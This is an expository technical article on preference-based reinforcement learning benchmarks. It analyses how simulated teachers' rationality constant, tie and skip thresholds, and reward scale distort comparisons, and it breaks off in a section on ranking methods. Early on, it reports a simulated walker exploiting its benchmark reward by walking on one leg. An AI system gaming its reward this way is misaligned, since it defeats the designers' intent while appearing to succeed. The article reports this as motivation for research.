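# How Implementation Choices Distort Benchmarks of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

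## How preference-based reinforcement learning is tested

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each step it receives the environment's *state* (for a simulated robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also gives the agent a *reward*, a single number, at every step. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over a stretch of behaviour, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

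Preference-based reinforcement learning exists because good reward functions are hard to write. A reward for walking has to trade off speed, energy and an upright torso (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023, *Preference Transformer*), and someone has to choose the weights. Agents also exploit whatever the designer left out. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on its benchmark's own reward, and the agent got maximum scores while walking on one leg. An agent trained with 200 comparisons from a human used both legs.

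If a task has no reward function, researchers can't score the agent's performance numerically, so they mostly use tasks that do have one. They hide the built-in reward from the learner, use it to answer the comparison questions in a person's place, and use it again at the end to score the agent. This built-in reward is called the *ground-truth reward*, and the program that uses it to answer the questions is called a *simulated teacher*.

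### The training loop

The usual design goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used it on Atari games and simulated robots. It runs like this:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the total *learned reward*, a neural network's estimate of what the teacher wants.
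2. A selection rule takes *segments* from the recorded behaviour, meaning short runs of consecutive states and actions, and puts them in pairs. It may choose pairs at random, or choose those on which several copies of the reward network disagree.
3. The teacher labels each pair. Either one segment is better, or the two are equally good, or the teacher cannot compare them and the pair drops out.
4. A supervised learning step refits the learned reward to all the labels so far.
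5. The agent goes back to acting and training, now on the refitted reward. The questions stop when the method has used up its *feedback budget*, the number of comparisons it may request.

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat{R}(A)$ for the learned return of segment $A$, that is, the learned rewards of its steps added up. The model's probability that the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ is

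$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp \hat{R}(A)}{\exp \hat{R}(A) + \exp \hat{R}(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B))\big)}.$$

Only the difference between the two returns matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. The label is a pair of numbers $y = (y_A, y_B)$: $(1,0)$ if the teacher prefers $A$, $(0,1)$ for $B$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Training then makes the cross-entropy loss as small as possible over the whole set of labelled pairs $\mathcal{D}$:

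$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( y_A \log P[A \succ B] + y_B \log P[B \succ A] \Big).$$

For example, let $A$ and $B$ be segments of three steps each (real ones are longer). The ground-truth rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in $A$, for a return of 2.2, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in $B$, for a return of 1.2. A simulated teacher that always picks the higher return picks $A$, so the label is $(1,0)$. Suppose that early in training the reward network wrongly gives $A$ a lower learned return than $B$, 0.3 against 0.8. The model then gives the teacher's choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.38$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.38 \approx 0.97$. Gradient descent raises the predicted rewards in $A$ and lowers those in $B$. When the learned returns reach 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

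The label would have been the same if $A$ had won by 0.01, because this kind of label records only the order of the two returns. A tie label would have pulled the two learned returns closer together.

### Why a program stands in for the person

The main reasons for using a simulated teacher are time and money. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds. The average answer took three to five seconds, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That is manageable for a demonstration, but much less so for a benchmark, where every method has to run on every task several times. Some robot-arm experiments allow 10,000 comparisons per run. At four seconds each, a person would need about 11 hours to label one run, and about 110 hours to label ten runs of a single algorithm on a single task. A simulated teacher answers immediately and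 for free. *SENIOR* (2025), which compares ways of choosing questions and exploring on six robot-arm tasks, uses a scripted teacher for this reason.

The other advantage of a simulated teacher is that the experimenter knows the true reward function. They can compute the trained agent's true return, and can also train a second agent directly on the true reward to see how good a result was achievable. A human teacher's reward function can't be observed, so the experimenter can't measure exactly whether the agent learned it.

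The drawback is that the same function produces both the labels and the score. *PB²* (2025) states that the hidden reward ranks the segments during training and then evaluates the finished policy. Such a test measures how well a method recovers a reward function from answers generated from that function under a rule the experimenter wrote. This is worth measuring, but it makes the answering rule part of the task, and changing the rule can make the task easier or harder.

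### B-Pref, the reference design

Early work mostly used a teacher that never makes mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected in *B-Pref* that real people do, and built a benchmark around simulated teachers with various faults. In their review of the field, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) call B-Pref the first benchmark to allow consistent evaluation without expensive human feedback. Much later work has reused parts of it.

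B-Pref has four tasks. Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent must learn to move. Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In all four, the agent receives the state directly instead of images, and the ground-truth reward gives some signal at every step. Segments are 50 steps long in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks.

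The teachers all run on one procedure with different settings. At its centre is the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with ground-truth rewards in place of learned ones and with two extra parameters:

$$P[A \succ B; \beta, \gamma] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))\big)}, \qquad G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

Here $H$ is the length of the segment and $r$ is the ground-truth reward. The *rationality constant* $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment: at zero it answers by coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it stops making errors. The discount $\gamma$ makes early steps count for less when it is below 1. The six teachers are:

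- Oracle always picks the segment with the higher ground-truth return.
- Stoc draws its answer at random from the formula, with $\beta = 1$.
- Mistake answers as Oracle does and then flips one answer in ten.
- Skip discards a pair when neither segment earns enough reward.
- Equal declares a tie when the two returns are close.
- Myopic uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so that in a 50-step segment the opening step carries about 0.6% of the weight of the last one.

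Each faulty teacher departs from Oracle in one respect only, which lets the experimenter trace a drop in performance to a particular fault. Lee and colleagues concede that no single one of them may resemble a person, and suggest combining them. (The settings are not free of slips. The main text gives Mistake an error rate of 0.1, while the appendix prints 0, which would make it a second Oracle.)

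Two algorithms serve as baselines, and they differ mainly in how they handle a reward that keeps changing while the agent learns. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues rebuilt on PPO, an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns only from behaviour its current policy has just produced. It discards old experience, so outdated rewards do no harm, but it needs a great deal of new experience. PEBBLE uses SAC, an *off-policy* algorithm, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards become outdated each time the reward network changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after every refit. PEBBLE also begins with a period of exploration without a teacher, in which the agent receives an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Without this period, the teacher would start by comparing clips of random movement, which are hard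 to judge and provide little information.

In the original PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 1,400 comparisons on three locomotion tasks, and it matched SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. Their version of PrefPPO, given up to 2,100 comparisons, fell short of PPO trained on that reward. B-Pref gives both algorithms the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing questions. It scores them by success rate on the arm tasks and by *normalised return* on the walking tasks, which is an agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE scored higher than PrefPPO in most environments. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the field needs methods more robust to wrong labels.

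Later papers reuse this design in whole or in part. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses the same four tasks, both algorithms and the labelling styles, and adds Cheetah-run. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) keeps PEBBLE as a baseline and simulates its feedback from the environment's reward. *PB²* cites B-Pref's Equal teacher but labels near-ties at random, whereas B-Pref labels them as ties. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour they are shown. These errors can be harder to detect with a method designed to filter out uniform errors.

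### The offline setting

In the *offline setting*, unlike the settings described so far, the agent cannot keep acting while it learns. As Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) define the problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the learner gets a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without rewards, which may come from experts, random policies or agents doing some other task. A teacher compares a small number of segments from the dataset, and the learner must find a good policy under the teacher's unknown reward without further interaction with the environment. Traditional methods first fit a reward to the labels, then use it to run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the dataset. Kim and colleagues, for example, drew pairs at random from public datasets, labelled between 100 and 1,000 of them per task themselves, and trained agents with an algorithm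 called Implicit Q-Learning. *PrefMMT* (2024) argues that the offline setting is fairer because every method sees the same data and labels, which removes differences in live feedback and data collection. Abdelkareem and colleagues use "offline" more broadly, applying it to PEBBLE because it learns from stored experience, even though its agent keeps acting throughout training.

### What counts as an artefact

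An *evaluation artefact* is a difference in measured results caused by how the test was built or run rather than by the methods being compared. Three other things can look similar in a table of scores.

A difference in scores can be due to luck. Training starts from random network weights and involves further random choices, so the same code gives different results with different random seeds. On Walker-walk with an Oracle teacher and 1,000 comparisons, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* reports a mean normalised return of 0.85 for plain PEBBLE and 0.90 for one of the paper's own variants, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.16 over ten seeds. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07, larger than the difference itself, so these results are not good evidence that the variant is better. More seeds would show whether the difference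 is due to luck, but they would not remove an artefact, which recurs in every run and looks more convincing as the error bars shrink.

For tasks that really are hard, the useful comparison is an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. *SENIOR* uses SAC in this way as an upper limit. If that agent also performs poorly, the difficulty is in controlling the body and has little to do with preferences.

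A real weakness of a method is hard to tell from an artefact, because both appear as a low score for one method under certain conditions. The practical test is to change an arbitrary setting of the benchmark and see whether the result holds. The poor scores with the Mistake teacher pass at least one such test. Mistake flips one answer in ten regardless of the units of reward, so the choice of units cannot explain the poor scores.

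With Stoc, the scale of the ground-truth reward can change the result of a test. Suppose all of a task's ground-truth rewards are multiplied by ten, a change that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call positive linear scaling in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Every policy's expected return is also multiplied by ten, so the policies keep their order, and Oracle gives the same labels. But Stoc's labels change. The pair worked by hand above had returns of 2.2 and 1.2, and at $\beta = 1$ Stoc picks the worse segment 27% of the time. After the multiplication the returns are 22 and 12, and Stoc picks the worse segment about once in 22,000 answers. The agent never sees the ground-truth reward, so the scaling affects it only through the labels, which now come from a nearly perfect teacher instead of a noisy one. An experimenter who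 ran both versions could easily report that one task is harder than the other, or that a method copes with noise in one and fails in the other, when only the unit of measurement differs. B-Pref sets $\beta$ to 1 for Stoc in all four tasks, though Lee and colleagues note that the scale of the ground-truth reward differs between environments.

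## The scale of returns and the error rate of a simulated teacher

The error rate of a random teacher depends on a single product. Take a pair of segments and let $\Delta$ be the better segment's ground-truth return minus the worse one's. Stoc, the random teacher in B-Pref, picks the worse segment with probability

$$e = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \Delta)}.$$

The teacher's error rate is 50% when $\beta\Delta$ is 0, 27% when it is 1, 10% at 2.2 and 1% at 4.6. Multiplying all of the task's rewards by a positive number $c$ changes every gap $\Delta$ to $c\Delta$. Since $\beta(c\Delta) = (c\beta)\Delta$, this has the same effect on the probability of each answer as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Lee and colleagues only compare segments of equal length, so the constant changes both returns by the same amount.

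So $\beta$ has a unit, "per point of reward", and setting it to 1 means different things on tasks with different reward scales. Descriptions of $\beta$ tend to obscure this by treating it as a trait of the teacher. Abdelkareem and colleagues call it the degree of "expert determinism". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the labeller's precision, but adds that nobody can estimate it without a calibration reward function, meaning a reward function known in advance. This is because, by the equivalence above, labels alone cannot distinguish a careless teacher with large differences in reward from a careful teacher with small ones. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter knows the reward function and can work out what $\beta = 1$ means on each task.

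### What β = 1 means on walking and arm tasks

B-Pref takes its tasks from two collections with very different *return scales*, that is, different sizes of the numbers in which returns are expressed. By convention, rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 a step, so a 50-step walking segment can earn at most 50. For Meta-World, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, give a range of 0 to 10 a step for the current reward functions, so a 25-step arm segment can earn up to 250. If the gap between two segments is a fraction $g$ of the maximum, the segments have $H$ steps and the highest reward per step is $r_{\max}$, the error rate is

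$$e = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta\, g\, H\, r_{\max})}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this gives:

| Gap, as a share of the maximum segment return | Walking tasks: gap in points | Walking tasks: wrong labels | Arm tasks: gap in points | Arm tasks: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 49% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 38% | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.6% | 12.5 | about 1 in 270,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 25 | practically none |

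A gap of 1% of the maximum return on the arm tasks gives the same error rate as a gap of 5% on the walking tasks, because $H r_{\max}$ is five times as large on the arm tasks. An experimenter who wanted equal percentage gaps to give equal error rates would have to set $\beta$ to 5 on the walking tasks or to 0.2 on the arm tasks, and keep it at 1 on the other set. B-Pref uses 1 on all tasks. Lee and colleagues tied the thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers to the agent's current performance to allow for the differences in scale, but did not adjust $\beta$.

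The figures for the arm tasks assume a particular version of Meta-World. McLean and colleagues report that its developers later replaced the original reward functions (V1) with new ones (V2) without documenting the change. On pick-place, where the arm has to carry an object to a goal, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 a step on success, so a 25-step segment could earn about 30,000 points. With a gap of 0.1%, or 30 points, Stoc would err about once in ten trillion answers, which makes it practically equivalent to Oracle.

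B-Pref very probably used V2, though this is an inference from its date. It came out in 2021, and *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that the Meta-World version of the time already had the rewritten rewards. B-Pref's installation instructions fetch the latest code from Meta-World's main development branch instead of a fixed version, so anyone who follows them after a change to the rewards gets a different Stoc teacher with the same B-Pref code.

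The switch has already misled people in a neighbouring field. McLean and colleagues compared Soft-Modularization and PaCo, two methods for learning ten Meta-World tasks at once. PaCo had the higher published success rate, 85.4% to 71.8%, but those numbers came from different reward versions. When they ran both methods themselves, Soft-Modularization did better on both V1 (71.4% to 26.2%) and V2 (84.9% to 73.6%). Their V2 result for PaCo is about 12 points below the published one, so the reward version may not fully explain the discrepancy. These agents trained directly on the ground-truth reward, whereas in B-Pref the scale affects training only through the labels.

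Oracle is immune to all this, because rescaling keeps the order of the returns. In the formula, it is the limit of very large $\beta$, where any gap above zero gives an error rate of zero, and a limit of that kind has no units left. (The B-Pref code writes Oracle as $\beta = -1$, which is a switch and not a value for the formula. A literal $-1$ would make the teacher prefer the worse segment.)

### What else changes the error rate

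Segment length acts much like scale. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.02 more than another at every step. With $\beta = 1$, Stoc mislabels 45% of such pairs when segments have 10 steps, 27% at 50 steps and 12% at 100. Doubling the length doubles the gap, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If the difference in reward instead varies randomly from step to step, with an average of zero, the typical gap grows only with the square root of the length. Most real pairs probably fall between these two cases. An experimenter who tries several segment lengths with Stoc therefore also tries several noise levels, and may attribute the gain from longer segments to the extra information they carry when part of it comes from more accurate labels.

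Discounting, by contrast, shrinks returns and so raises a random teacher's error rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the Myopic teacher, the weights on 50 steps add up to about 10 instead of 50. B-Pref's Myopic teacher makes no random errors, so the discount only affects which segment counts as better. But a teacher that was both random and short-sighted would be noisier than expected from either setting alone. On a walking task, a 1% gap spread evenly over the segment shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 points, and the error rate rises from 38% to 48%. On an arm task, the error rate rises from 7.6% to 28%. The experimenter could prevent this by dividing the discounted return by the sum of the weights and multiplying by the number of steps.

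Reward *shaping*, which adds points for intermediate progress, changes gaps less uniformly. One common form gives each state a "potential", a score for how promising it is, and adds every change in potential to the agent's reward. This doesn't change the best policy. Over a segment, the additions sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, discounting aside. Take the pair from the previous section, with returns of 2.2 and 1.2, and suppose the worse segment gains 0.8 more in potential than the better one. The gap falls from 1 to 0.2, and Stoc's error rate rises from 27% to 45%. If the worse segment gains 1.5 more, the order reverses and Oracle's answer changes too. Multiplying rewards by a constant therefore doesn't affect Oracle's answers, but other reward changes that leave the task the same can.

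The error rate also changes during a single run as the agent improves. The following numbers for a walking task are invented but plausible. Early on, two segments of flailing earn 0.02 and 0.03 a step, so their returns differ by half a point and Stoc errs 38% of the time. Midway, the agent sometimes walks and sometimes stumbles, earning 0.6 and 0.3 a step, and Stoc errs about once in three million answers. Near the end, nearly everything is good walking, at 0.95 and 0.96 a step, and the error rate is back to 38%. Wrong labels could do the most to misdirect the agent at the start, when the error rate is high.

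The error rate also depends on how the algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Quadruped with the Equal teacher and counted how often the teacher declared a tie. Ties were more common when the algorithm picked pairs its reward networks were uncertain about than when it picked pairs in other ways, though uncertainty-based selection still reached higher returns. Since Equal declares a tie when two returns are close, uncertainty-based selection must pick closer pairs. With Stoc, errors fall mainly on close pairs, so an algorithm that picks uncertain pairs gets more wrong labels at the same $\beta$ than one that picks pairs at random.

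### Does the pattern show in B-Pref?

The arithmetic suggests that replacing Oracle with Stoc should reduce an algorithm's performance less on the arm tasks than on the walking tasks. The published results do not settle whether it does. Lee and colleagues plot learning curves for every teacher on all four tasks, but they discuss Stoc and Mistake together and do not report the share of labels that Stoc got wrong on each task.

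A smaller loss on the arm tasks would in any case be weak evidence, because the two groups of tasks differ in several other ways. PEBBLE had 500 to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks, and with that many labels a reward network can average out a lot of noise. The arm tasks are scored by success, so an arm that presses the button clumsily still gets full credit, whereas a walker loses return for every clumsy step. Lee and colleagues also tuned the algorithms' settings separately for each task, which may have made some of them more tolerant of bad labels than others.

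The Mistake teacher's error rate does not depend on the reward scale, so comparing it with Stoc can help separate the effect of scale from those of the budget, the score and the tuning, which affect both teachers' results in the same way. If an algorithm lost about as much on the arm tasks as on the walking tasks with Mistake, but much less on the arm tasks with Stoc, the reward scale would be the likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because Mistake also flips labels on pairs with a large gap in return, which Stoc almost never gets wrong. A more direct experiment would rerun the walking tasks with $\beta = 5$ and the arm tasks with $\beta = 0.2$, and check whether the larger losses now occur on the arm tasks.

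Until someone does this, readers should be careful with summaries such as Abdelkareem and colleagues' statement that performance degrades significantly once the expert's preferences become more stochastic. That may well be right, but the increase in randomness differs from task to task. A method's average drop in performance over the four tasks therefore combines results from tasks where the noise may be quite heavy with results from tasks where there may be almost none.

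### Comparing methods within one task

A fixed $\beta$ still allows a fair comparison of methods on the same task, because they face the same teacher. If PEBBLE outperforms PrefPPO on Walker-walk with the Stoc teacher at $\beta = 1$, we can conclude that it is better at learning that task from that teacher without knowing the teacher's error rate. Most of the comparisons that B-Pref was built for are of this kind. The same reasoning does not justify comparisons between tasks, or the claim that a method is "robust to noise" in general.

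Even within one task, two methods that face the same answering rule may receive different shares of wrong labels, because they may ask different questions. A method that asks harder questions should perhaps get more wrong labels, as it would from a person, but how many more depends on the units of reward. Suppose method U picks pairs at random, with a typical gap in return of 5 points, and method D picks pairs it is uncertain about, with a typical gap of 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, U gets 0.7% wrong labels and D gets 38%, so D may lose even though its questions are more informative. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, U gets practically no wrong labels and D gets only 0.7%, so D keeps the benefit of its better questions. The ranking of U and D could therefore flip with the task, the methods and $\beta$ unchanged.

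So a result with Stoc holds for one task at one noise level. Running each method at several values of $\beta$, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, would show whether the ranking depends on the noise level. It would also make the choice of units matter much less, since changing the units has the same effect as rescaling $\beta$.

### Fixing the noise level in advance

One remedy is to measure gaps in return relative to the spread of returns on the task. The experimenter computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ground-truth returns in a reference set of segments and sets $\beta = k/\sigma$, with the same $k$ on every task. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies both the gaps and $\sigma$ by $c$, so the error rates do not change. With $k = 2.2$, a gap of one standard deviation gives a wrong label 10% of the time on any task.

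Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use several measures of this relative kind. They simulate six types of feedback in ten environments, among them comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, and "descriptions", which give the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions. For comparisons they leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. For ratings, they sort returns into ten bins of equal width and add noise in proportion to the ten-point scale, and for descriptions they add noise in proportion to the range of the clusters' rewards. None of these quantities depends on the units of reward. To put errors into comparisons, they disturb the rewards first and then label each pair by the disturbed values, so that errors fall mainly on close pairs, as they do with Stoc. (A warning for anyone who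 borrows their settings: in their noise formulas $\beta$ stands for the amount of noise, so a higher value means a worse teacher, while elsewhere in the same paper it is the usual rationality constant.)

Metz and colleagues scale the noise to each signal's range instead of using arbitrary units for each type of feedback, so they can also compare how much noise affects each type. In the simulated environments HalfCheetah and Walker, noise weakened the correlation between learned and ground-truth reward more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, and Metz and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the reward model gave less weight to pairs that were nearly equal.

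The result of any such scheme depends on where the reference segments come from. Metz and colleagues draw theirs from 20 saved stages of training, so the segments include both good and bad behaviour and have a wide spread of returns. Segments from a finished agent alone would have a much smaller spread, which would give a larger $\beta$ and a more accurate teacher.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), a simulated user moves a slider between −1 and 1 to show how strongly it prefers one robot path over another. The program instead divides the difference in reward by the largest difference between any two paths (or by a set fraction of it), then adds random noise. A path that is better by a tenth of the largest difference puts the slider at 0.1 before noise is added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slider ends up on the wrong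 side of zero 16% of the time, before rounding, regardless of the units of reward. However, this method is sensitive to extremes. If a task gives 1,200 points for success and a few points for everything short of it, nearly all comparisons between failed attempts land close to zero and the answers are mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to one rare, large reward, though not immune.

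The other remedy is to choose the error rate and solve for $\beta$. For a single pair this only means turning the formula around:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{e} - 1\right).$$

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses the same relation to estimate a teacher's $\beta$ from how often the teacher prefers the worse of two items. If the gap in value between the items is unknown, the method recovers $\beta$ only up to a scaling factor, which is enough to compare teachers as long as they all judge the same pair. In a simulation the gap is known, so an experimenter can choose $\beta$ to produce a given error rate. To get 10% errors at a gap of 5% of the maximum return, the experimenter would set $\beta$ to 0.88 on B-Pref's walking tasks, to 0.18 on its arm tasks, and to about 0.0015 on pick-place with the V1 rewards.

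A benchmark designer would more likely want a certain average error rate over many pairs. No closed formula gives the right $\beta$, but a simple search finds it because the average falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, from 50% towards zero if there are no exact ties. For example, suppose three pairs from a walking task have gaps of 0.5, 5 and 15 points. At $\beta = 1$ the error rates are 38%, 0.7% and practically zero, for an average of 12.8%. On an arm task with the same relative gaps (2.5, 25 and 75 points), the average is only 2.5%. Bringing both averages to 10% requires a $\beta$ of about 1.7 on the walking task and 0.34 on the arm task. Nearly all the errors then fall on the closest pair, which Stoc gets wrong 30% of the time. A teacher that flips one label in ten at random has the same average but spreads its errors over all three pairs, so two teachers with equal error rates are not necessarily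 equally hard to learn from.

Other work changes the $\beta$ that the learner assumes but not the teacher itself. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that assuming too high a value is particularly harmful when inferring a reward, and that estimating $\beta$ from data avoids this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies $\beta$ from one answer to the next, according to how reliable each answer is likely to be. Both approaches may help a learner cope with a bad teacher, but a benchmark designer still can't tell from $\beta$ how bad the teacher is, because even a separate $\beta$ for every answer multiplies a difference in reward, so its value depends on the units of reward.

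Both remedies leave the experimenter to decide whether to fix $\beta$ before training or keep adjusting it. If $\beta$ is fixed from a reference set, every method gets labels from the same rule, but the error rate drifts as the agent improves. Adjusting $\beta$ during training can hold the error rate steady, but two methods at different stages of learning then get labels from different rules. A fixed $\beta$ seems preferable for comparing methods, provided that the experimenter also records how many labels were wrong in each run. These errors are easy to count because the program already has the correct answer to every question.

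## Ties, skipped questions and mistakes in simulated feedback

All the simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref follow the same four steps for each pair of segments:

1. Skip: if even the better segment's return is below a skip threshold, the teacher discards the pair.
2. Tie: otherwise, if the two returns differ by less than the *tie threshold*, the teacher answers $(0.5, 0.5)$.
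3. Choose: otherwise, the teacher draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula, using its $\beta$ and $\gamma$.
4. Flip: with probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reverses that preference.

The order matters for teachers that combine several faults. A tie ends the procedure, so the teacher never flips one. Otherwise, the teacher may flip the choice from step 3, whether or not that choice was correct. At $\beta = 1$ and a gap of one point, the teacher picks the worse segment in step 3 27% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the final label is then wrong $0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.73 \times 0.1 \approx 32\%$ of the time. Steps 1 and 2 do not apply the discount $\gamma$, so a short-sighted teacher would judge ties on the whole segment but preferences mostly on its last few timesteps.

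In B-Pref's pseudocode, each round of feedback has a fixed number of questions, so a skipped pair uses up a question without adding a label.

### A threshold that moves with the agent

The formula by which Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's performance is

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current policy's average return over an episode. $R_{\text{avg}}/T$ is the agent's average reward per step, so the threshold is a tenth of what the agent earns in a typical segment. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, it is 0.5 points when the agent averages 100 and 4.5 points when it averages 900.

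Multiplying all rewards by a constant scales the gaps and the threshold by the same factor, so the threshold adapts to the units of reward, but the rule has side effects.

The teacher changes during training. Given two segments with returns of 33 and 30, the Equal teacher prefers the first while the agent averages less than 600. Once the average passes 600, the threshold exceeds 3 and the teacher calls the same pair a tie. The earlier answers stay in the training set, so by the end the reward network is fitting a mix of early labels that reflect small differences in return and later labels that treat them as ties.

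Two methods on the same task also face different teachers. Suppose PEBBLE averages 800 at some point in training and PrefPPO averages 300. Their tie thresholds are then 4 and 1.5, so a pair whose gap falls between those values is a tie for PEBBLE but a preference for PrefPPO. If ties hurt learning, the threshold rule holds back whichever method is ahead, and if they help, it increases the lead. With Stoc at a fixed $\beta$, both methods would at least face the same answering rule.

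Adding a constant to every reward also changes how the teacher responds, even though the difference in total reward between any two segments stays the same. Suppose the agent averages 100 points per 1,000-step episode and the experimenter adds 1 to the reward at every step. The average rises to 1,100 and the tie threshold rises from 0.5 to 5.5. The Skip teacher stops skipping altogether, because every 50-step segment now earns at least 50 points.

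The formula fails when returns are zero or negative. At an average return of zero, the threshold is zero and Equal never declares a tie, which makes it the same as Oracle. The same happens at an average of −200, where the threshold is −1, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. The effect on Skip is worse. A typical segment then earns −10, which is below the threshold, so the teacher discards typical pairs and keeps only those with an exceptionally good segment. Read literally, the procedure also affects Oracle, whose skip threshold of 0 would discard any pair with two negative returns.

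B-Pref's own tasks avoid this because their rewards are not negative. Applying the rule to a task with penalties requires a different threshold, such as a fraction of the standard deviation of returns, which Metz and colleagues use to exclude pairs with similar returns.

### Why imperfect teachers might beat a perfect one

Lee and colleagues found that agents did better on Quadruped with the Equal and Skip teachers than with Oracle. They show the size of the difference only in plots, over ten runs, and do not test what caused it.

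In discussing this result, they describe Skip as dropping pairs with "similar behaviors", but their procedure drops pairs in which neither segment's return reaches a threshold. The two descriptions are close on these tasks because rewards cannot be negative, so two returns below the threshold also differ by less than the threshold. Skip and Equal use the same factor of 0.1, so for an agent at a given level, Equal would call a tie on every pair that Skip discards. The two teachers may therefore do better for the same reason, which is that Oracle's answers on nearly equal pairs do some harm.

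A correct label can do harm. Let $P$ be the reward model's probability that $A$ is preferred. The slope of the loss with respect to the learned gap $\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B)$ is $P - 1$ if the label says $A$ is better and $P - 0.5$ if the label is a tie. For a pair the model scores equally, $P$ is 0.5, so the slopes are −0.5 and 0. Oracle's label therefore pushes the two learned returns apart equally hard whether the true gap is 0.01 or 40. When the segments are almost equally good, the network has to use some difference between them to fit the label, and that difference may be irrelevant, such as the position of a leg.

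There are other possible explanations:

- Tie labels carry information that Oracle's labels lack, because they tell the network that two returns are close. This could explain Equal's advantage but not Skip's, since a skipped pair tells the network nothing.
- The choice of questions may magnify the effect. All the methods in this comparison asked about pairs on which their reward networks disagreed, and such pairs tend to be close, so the handling of close pairs matters more than it would with random questions.
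- Ties may work as a general safeguard against overconfidence. Lee and colleagues did test something similar. They softened every label from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.95, 0.05)$ and found marginal gains over five runs. But they did this on Walker with the Mistake teacher, and it softens the labels of clear pairs as much as those of close ones.
- It may be luck. The result concerns one task out of four.

Testing a teacher that discards near-ties instead of labelling them would separate the benefit of the information in ties from the harm done by Oracle's labels. If this teacher did as well as Equal, the gain would come from removing those labels. If it did worse, the information in the ties would matter as well. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen pairs would show how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

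### A method that needs fine distinctions

Ties can also determine which method wins. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes LiRE, which sorts segments into a ranked list. The teacher compares each new segment with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the segment has a place. If the teacher declares a tie, the new segment joins the other segment's group. LiRE then trains the reward network on all the pairs that the list implies. With up to 100 questions per list, a list holds about 47 segments in 9 groups and yields about 11 labelled pairs per question.

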